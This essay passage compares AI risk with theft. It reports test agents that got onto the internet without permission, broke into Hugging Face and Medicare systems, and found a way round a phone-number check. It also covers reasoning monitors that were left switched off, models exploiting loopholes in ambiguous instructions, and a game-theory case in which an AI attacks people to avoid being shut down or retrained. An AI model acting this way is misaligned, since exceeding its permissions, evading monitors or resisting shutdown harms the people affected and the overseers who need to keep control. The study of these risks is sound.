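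The companies missed things too. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and was told they no longer worked.

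Still, none of these reports describes an agent that gained money or kept control of anything after its owner ended the test. Taking something requires a way to keep it, and these agents had none. One of Anthropic's models couldn't pay for the phone number it needed to open an email account. It tried several ways of getting the money, and was delayed only until it found a free email service that didn't ask for a number.

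The companies had also switched off safeguards that they use in public products. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise systems in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If that had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, the remaining seven would have had far less help. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that the kind of controls they favor work when people use them, though their opponents can reply that the developers, who know these systems best, didn't use them.

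### What the law did afterwards

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that AI has cut the time between finding a software fault and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, warnings that take days to reach the people in charge will often come too late.

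OpenAI probably committed no crime under current Australian law, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Australian news reports. The federal police did not open a case because nobody had made a formal complaint. Hanson expects AI suppliers to monitor their systems because they are liable for damage, but OpenAI seems to face no legal penalty in this case.

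In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the break-in. It plans a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents and a regulator that could fine them. It will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that fines won't deter such rich companies and said their executives should face criminal liability. The government doesn't plan to introduce the law until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to tell anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

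### Fraud with AI's help

Criminals who use AI usually want money, and they often need someone to send it. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of the officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

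The employee checked the request, but through a channel that the fraudsters controlled. Several familiar faces seemed to confirm it, though they all came from one source. A call to the officer's known number before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money.

A Ferrari executive did better that July when he received messages and then a phone call from someone imitating the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. He asked the caller which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The check worked because the answer was unlikely to be in any recording the fraudster could have used. It might have failed if the fraudster had also been reading the executive's email.

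In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints, with losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. About 21,000 of the complaints concerned the kind of business fraud that Arup suffered, with losses of $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 each. Most of the centre's figures are sorted by type of fraud and don't show how much of it AI made possible. Victims often don't know whether a person or a program wrote the message that fooled them. Many never file a complaint, so the true losses are probably higher.

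Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got an email that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. The groups were small, and people who click on a link may still not send money. But an expert needs time to research each victim, whereas a program can do it for thousands. AI may therefore increase the number of attempts more than it makes each one convincing.

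Banks can also reverse some payments after a victim has been fooled. When victims report a transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the banks to freeze the money, and in 2024 banks froze about two-thirds of the money in the cases the team took up. Those cases cover only fraud that someone noticed in time, so the figure for all fraud would be much lower. A freeze, like the phone call to a known number, works no matter how persuasive the fraudster was.

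The criminals in these cases kept the money. An AI agent trying to get money for itself would face the same checks, and would also need an account that nobody could freeze.

### Bargaining against a better negotiator

Ruth might also lose money in a trade she agrees to. Suppose she won't sell her display cabinet for less than $60, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If they bargain equally well, they might settle on $80. A much better negotiator might get the cabinet for $65, which costs Ruth $15 compared with an even split. But he can't get it for $50 unless he deceives her or changes her mind about what it is worth.

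In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude models do this kind of bargaining. Sixty-nine of its employees each had $100 to spend on one another's belongings, and AI agents did all the buying and selling for them. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. Those with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they were worse off. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

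The volunteers worked for the company that makes the models, and the goods were cheap. Still, the result suggests a problem for Hanson's idea that people can rely on competing advisers. Ruth can replace a bad adviser only if she can tell that it is bad, and she can't tell from the price she got whether she could have got a better one.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), AI agents negotiated as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and some models again got significantly better results than others. Some agents also spent more than their budget or accepted unreasonable deals. If Ruth's agent made this kind of mistake, it might sell her cabinet for $50, so the limit she sets protects her only if the agent keeps to it.

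AI agents can gain in negotiations through their tactics and manner as well as through better reasoning. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could improve its results against GPT-4 by about 20% by pretending to be desperate. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition with about 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the gains.

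Skill could plausibly turn into wealth through many small gains. A firm that gained $15 on each of a million purchases would make $15 million, and every seller would have agreed to the price. That wealth isn't power over people who refuse to deal with the firm, unless the firm becomes so large that they have nobody else to deal with.

### Loopholes in tests and in court

Schneier expected AI to find loopholes in tax law, and researchers have started to test this. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme asked models to check strategies for reducing American taxes, fill in missing steps and invent whole strategies. They report that a model found an entirely new strategy, and they hope tax authorities will use such models to find loopholes first.

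Models also exploit ambiguity in simpler settings. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. For example, giving someone "some" of a collection normally means giving a fair number, but handing over one item could technically satisfy the instruction. The stronger models often recognised the ambiguity and chose the reading that suited their goal.

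A court can reject a technically correct reading of a law. In 1935 the United States Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory, who had set up a company for a few days to pay less tax on some shares. She had followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the court held that the law wasn't meant for this kind of reorganisation. American law now lets the tax authority disregard many transactions whose only real purpose is to avoid tax.

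A model that invents a tax strategy therefore still needs a taxpayer with enough income to use it, and the strategy must survive a legal challenge. The experiments measure whether models can find loopholes, but not how much money anyone would keep. Researchers could have models propose strategies under the tax law of, say, 2010, without access to anything later, and have tax judges rule on them. If the judges upheld many more of a stronger model's strategies than a weaker one's, that would be much better evidence than the current experiments that skill can get money from the state.

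### Giving AI authority because it pays

Sceptics say that an AI has no authority unless people grant it some, but people have strong reasons to grant it. If an AI can handle a business owner's orders and payments for $200 a month and a bookkeeper costs $1,500, the owner saves $1,300 a month by giving the AI access to her accounts, and the AI doesn't have to persuade or threaten her to get it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through many decisions like this, without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

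Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by automated firms with states funded by oil. A government that relies on income tax has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content, while one that relies on oil revenue can neglect them. A government that got most of its revenue from automated firms might be able to neglect them too. Those firms could also use their money to influence politics and the media, which would make it harder for voters to restrict the firms. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't solve this problem, because each owner might be responding to the same pressure to replace people.

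Firms had started to delegate work to AI agents by 2025, though not very far. In a McKinsey survey that summer, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. In any single business function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 10% said their organisation was expanding its use of agents. Using an agent can mean anything from having it draft replies to letting it approve payments, so these figures are weak evidence of how much authority firms have handed over.

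Ruth can legally take back her AI's access whenever she likes, but she may not be able to afford to. Suppose two rival shops also use AI and have cut their prices. If she goes back to using only a human bookkeeper, she pays $1,300 a month more than they do and may lose customers. All three owners might prefer that everyone used human bookkeepers, but none wants to be the first to switch back. A law that applied to all three would remove this problem, as long as the government wasn't under similar pressure from other countries.

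OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is evidence on both sides. The company paused part of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and accepted significant costs and delays, so a firm can withdraw what it has granted even when competitors are close behind. But it also plans to use more AI to test its defences, and it eventually wants systems that can shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person, because people are too slow to watch thousands of agents by themselves. OpenAI will depend more on such monitoring as it improves.

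Critics of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people would still own the firms and have the vote. Owners can keep a great deal of power without working, as shareholders do now. But this would protect people who own shares much better than those who live on wages. The reply also assumes that property and votes would still count when their holders were no longer needed, an assumption that *Gradual Disempowerment* questions.

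### Whether AI should own property

AI systems can't currently own property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer. They are concerned with AI whose goals differ from ours. People would want to switch such an AI off or retrain it, so it would have a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein analyse this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In the table, each side either leaves the other alone or attacks. The first number in each cell is how well people do and the second is how well the AI does. The numbers are only illustrative.

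| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores one more point by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would get 3 if they left each other alone.

Suppose the AI can now own property, make contracts and sue people who break them. The two sides can then trade, and if neither attacks, years of trade add 2 points to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 5. An AI that expects people to keep the peace does better by keeping it too, since it gets 5 from peace and only 4 from attacking. Trade can begin with small deals in which neither side risks much, and each deal that goes well gives both sides more reason to trust each other.

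However, an AI that expects an attack should still attack, because its payoff is then 1 rather than 0. The right to trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each side still needs assurance that the other won't attack, just as Ruth needs to know that paying a threatener will end the matter.

The argument also depends on how much an attack would gain. If the AI became so strong that a successful attack was worth 8 points, peace at 5 would no longer be enough to prevent one. People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while they still could. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described this problem as a cause of wars between countries, since a rising power can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

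Economists often answer that even a far more productive party gains from trade, because it can concentrate on what it does best and buy the rest. This principle, called comparative advantage, compares trading with not trading, but an AI might also be able to take what it wants. Suppose Ruth's shop produces goods worth $100 a day on land where an AI's computers could produce $500 worth. The AI might gain a little by trading with her, but it would gain more by having the land. If it is able to take the land, only the law or its own interests will make it pay her price instead.

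Rights would also give a capable system much of what the sceptics say it lacks. An AI with money could hire people, rent computers and buy Ruth's building. And the right to own things may mean little to some systems, such as an agent whose only aim is to pass a test and which stops running when the test ends. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own when they broke into the three organisations.

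Guive Assadi, who has also written in favour of AI property rights, gives a different reason why an AI with property might respect ours. Taking people's property would set a precedent, and each AI might fear that stronger AIs would later take its property too. Hanson makes a similar argument about why workers don't rob retirees.

Say AIs own 90% of the world's wealth and people own 10%. If the AIs took everything and shared it in proportion to what they already had, each would have 100/90 of its previous wealth, a gain of about 11%. Let *q* be the extra chance that an AI then loses everything in a later round of taking. The theft pays on average only if

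(1 − *q*) × 100/90 > 1

that is, if *q* is below 10%. If people owned only 1%, the gain would be so small that even a 1% chance of being next would cancel it out. On this argument, people could be fairly safe even after they had become relatively poor.

The strongest AIs would be the most able to take property and would have the least to fear from setting a precedent for taking it. Taking from one group also doesn't always make everyone else's property less secure. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokee out of Georgia, although they had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but the removal went ahead. Georgia gave the land to white settlers in a lottery, and the settlers' own property rights survived.

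The settlers could treat the Cherokee as a special case because everyone knew who was Cherokee. AIs could separate themselves from people at least as easily. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if people and AIs own property through the same companies and funds, so that nobody could take the human share without damaging the rest.

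## Whether fear of AI is proportionate when compared with fear of theft

Whether people fear AI too much depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, not on how many people fear it. These are easier to estimate for theft, because governments have counted thefts for decades.

### How common theft is

The United States measures theft in two ways. The FBI adds up the crimes that police forces record. The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks a large sample of households what happened to them, whether or not they told the police. These are the police-recorded rates per 100,000 people from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026):

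| Crime | 2006 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 731.7 | 231.0 | 193.6 |
| Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) | 2,203.6 | 1,274.1 | 1,144.1 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 399.4 | 256.0 | 197.0 |

All three rates were at their lowest in 20 years in 2025. Burglary had fallen by 74% since 2006 and larceny by 48%.

The police never hear about most thefts. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of only 30% of property crimes that year. For every 1,000 households, the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) found 12.0 burglaries or cases of trespassing and 79.3 other thefts, not counting stolen vehicles. The police heard about 41% of the NCVS burglaries, or 4.9 per 1,000 households. This roughly agrees with the FBI's 2024 burglary rate, which is 5.8 per 1,000 households, assuming about 2.5 people per household. The FBI rate also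 includes break-ins at shops and offices.

Some households experience more than one property crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* reports that 7.34% of households had at least one. There were 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households, so the affected households averaged about 1.3 each.

Property crime fell again in 2025, by 19%, from 138.0 to 111.2 per 1,000 households, according to preliminary NCVS figures in The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*. Both 138.0 and 97.6 are rates for 2024. They differ because the Bureau tested a new questionnaire on half of the sample that year, with more specific questions to help people remember incidents. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports that only 53% of eligible households completed the 2025 interviews.

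The long-term trend is less clear than it appears from the FBI's figures. *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, by the crime analyst Jeff Asher, describes property crime as far below its 1990s level but about the same as it has been for most of the last 20 years.

Identity theft is more common than burglary. In a 2021 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, about 9% of people aged 16 or over, or 24 million, had been victims in the previous year. In many of these cases, the thief used the victim's existing bank or credit card account.

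People's fears partly reflect how common a crime is. Identity theft is common, and it worries more people than most other crimes do. But fear doesn't follow changes in crime rates very closely. Police-recorded burglary fell by 9% in 2024 and larceny by 7%, yet fear of property theft in Chapman's surveys stayed about the same between 2024 and 2025.

Hiester's *Public sees crime levels as less problematic than in years past* describes a Gallup survey from October 2025 in which 49% of Americans called crime a very or extremely serious problem, down from 56% a year earlier. That decline matches the crime figures. But only 12% said crime was a serious problem where they lived, and 69% of Republicans said it was a serious national problem, compared with 37% of Democrats. People's views of national crime seem to depend on politics and the news as well as on crime. If fear of crime is only loosely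 connected to a danger that officials count every year, we shouldn't expect fear of AI to be a precise measure of risk.

### Counting harm from AI

Existing records cover only some of the harm AI does now. The break-ins of 2026 are on record, but fraud statistics rarely show how many losses involved AI. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, so they miss harm that no journalist heard about. A survey like the NCVS could ask a random sample of households whether they had lost money or work because of AI in the past year. Many victims wouldn't know, though, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

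A catastrophe in which AI kills most or all people has never happened, so its rate can't be estimated from past cases. The lack of one so far is very weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance had been 10% a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, there would still have been a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting through four years without one. Showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below two in a million would take over a million years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

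### A burglary and a catastrophe in dollars

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ruth has a 1% chance of a burglary this year, which is close to the National Crime Victimization Survey rate, and that a burglary would cost her $3,000. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $3,000, or $30.

To compare this with a risk of death, we need to put a price on the risk. American government departments use the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation set at $13.7 million for 2024. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

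The yearly risk of death that costs Ruth as much as the burglary is

$30 / $13,700,000 ≈ 0.0000022

or about 2.2 in a million. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 115 in a million, so this is about a fiftieth of the average American's risk of dying in a road accident. The table shows what other risks would cost her.

| Ruth's yearly risk of death from AI | Expected cost | Compared with the burglary |
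|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $0.14 | Much smaller |
| 1 in a million | $13.70 | About half |
| 2.2 in a million | $30 | Equal |
| 10 in a million | $137 | Over four times as large |
| 500 in a million | $6,850 | Over 200 times as large |

If Ruth puts the risk from AI at one in a million and her neighbour puts it at ten in a million, Ruth will conclude that burglary is the larger danger and her neighbour will conclude that AI is. Neither can show that the other is wrong, because nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened.

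### What the sum leaves out

The $30 doesn't include Ruth's distress. After a burglary she might sleep badly for months or lose her grandmother's ring, and she might pay far more than $30 a year to avoid that. If she counts the burglary as a $10,000 loss, her chance of being killed by AI has to be 7.3 in a million for the two risks to be equally bad.

The calculation also counts only Ruth's death. A burglary affects one household, but the catastrophe would kill her son too. If she values his life as much as her own, the two dangers are equal when the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1.1 in a million. A government would have to count everyone. A yearly risk of 2.2 in a million to each of 340 million Americans amounts to about 750 expected deaths, valued at $10 billion. By comparison, $30 for each of 134 million households is $4 billion. Neither figure includes the people who would never be born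 if humanity died out.

Counting more lives makes AI look worse, but the same method can lead to absurd results. Suppose the brilliant stranger returns and tells Ruth he will destroy the world unless she gives him $500. Under the earlier rule for threats, the harm is 8 billion lives at $13.7 million each, or about $1.1 × 10¹⁷, so Ruth should pay if she thinks refusing raises the chance of the world being destroyed by more than one in 220 trillion.

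Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Hardly anyone thinks Ruth should pay. She has no way to tell a chance that small from zero, and another stranger could threaten to destroy the world if she *does* pay. An enormous harm multiplied by a more or less made-up probability is a poor guide to action.

But this isn't a good reason to ignore AI. People act on risks as small as the break-even risk of 2.2 in a million, for example by regulating chemicals in drinking water. The bigger difficulty is that estimates of AI risk rest mostly on arguments, whereas scientists can test chemicals. Also, the people who fear AI most don't think the probability is tiny.

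### What AI researchers estimate

In October 2023, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%.

Spread evenly over the century, a 5% risk is about 500 in a million each year (the last row of the table). The researchers' estimate would have to be more than 200 times too high for burglary to be the larger danger to Ruth. But some of the 5% covers outcomes in which people lose control and survive, so it isn't all risk of death. The risk may also be much lower now than it will be in 30 years.

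The survey has more serious weaknesses. Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than the rest. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect society. The researchers also answered before the systems of the last three years existed, and may have changed their minds since.

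The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. Another group estimated the chance of extinction or a similar disaster *because people couldn't control AI*, and their median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so at least one of the medians must be a poor guide. The researchers' combined forecasts were also 69 years apart on two questions that mean nearly the same thing. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116.

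The 5% therefore shows that many people in the field don't regard the risk as negligible, but it doesn't measure that risk the way the NCVS burglary rate measures burglary.

### Fear of the different

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI has little to do with evidence. In Quillette, he calls it "othering", or suspicion of a group because it seems different from us. He blames prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and fear of change made worse by our ignorance of what future AI will be like. Elsewhere he adds that our descendants will also have values very different from ours, yet people don't fear them in the same way.

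If he is right, people could fear AI more than a burglar who would do them just as much harm, because the burglar is human and familiar. But the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is too strong, since someone who dislikes all dogs is still right to avoid one that is about to bite.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, or to create a future with nothing of value in it. Hanson thinks AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things, so he concludes that the extra fear must be favouritism towards our own group.

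Whether fear of AI is proportionate depends on whether Hanson is right about what AIs are likely to do, and Carlsmith finds Hanson's case under-argued. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will train them to fit into human jobs. Carlsmith replies that an AI could do a human job well without having human values. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would keep working if AIs had most of the force. He adds that some differences justify fear, and that parents who try to stop a man who enjoys murder and is gaining power, for example, aren't prejudiced.

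Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about our descendants more seriously. Hanson says human values have changed mainly through competition and chance, rather than because people reasoned their way to better ones. Carlsmith points out that even if this continued until our descendants cared about nothing we value, AI would be no less frightening. We would also have reason to worry about our descendants, and perhaps to try to influence their values.

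He is uneasy about that conclusion, since we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. He would rather ask what the Greeks would think. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he thinks reason had little to do with the change.

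A reader replied that Carlsmith had missed Hanson's further argument that AIs may be no more likely to unite against humans than clever people are to unite against everyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give some reason to doubt this.

Others think the public fears AI too little. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines humanity getting an email from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. He expects this would cause pandemonium, and finds the reaction to the likely arrival of superhuman AI underwhelming by comparison. The comparison shows that a danger can be serious decades before it arrives. But people are building AI and could decide to stop, whereas they could not prevent the aliens from coming.

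Yudkowsky goes further, and Hanson quotes him as saying that if people build superhuman AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". If he is right, the comparison with burglary is pointless, because the harm from AI would far outweigh the loss of Ruth's belongings at any plausible value. The half of Americans who said in Chapman's survey that they were afraid of AI would also mostly be afraid of the wrong thing, since the question was about jobs.

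### Naming the most important problem

Someone can be afraid of AI and still want the government to deal with food prices first. In July 2026, Gallup asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. 2% named crime or violence, and fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup (2026) classified as "advancement of computers/technology". Far more named the government or poor leadership (28%), immigration (12%), the economy in general (11%) or the cost of living (11%).

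Gallup had no separate category for AI, so it may have counted some answers about AI under unemployment or elsewhere. With a sample of about 1,200 people, the margin of error on the 2% is roughly one point. But crime ranked above technology in every month from January to July, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

In April 2026, only 2% of Americans named crime in response to Gallup's open question, but 47% called violent crime a very big problem when asked about it directly, according to Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*. The low Gallup figure therefore doesn't mean people think crime is unimportant. A direct question about AI would likewise produce a much higher figure than Gallup's open one.

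Voters polled before the November 2026 midterm elections also put other issues first. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been the top issue for four years. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. Yet in a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People may object strongly to AI when it affects where they live and still not vote on that basis.

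These results support Russell and Yudkowsky better if they are complaining about priorities rather than fear. About half of Americans say they are afraid of what AI will do to jobs, but fewer than one in 200 named technology as the country's most important problem. The gap is similar for crime, but the country already has police, courts and insurance to deal with theft, and far less in place for AI.
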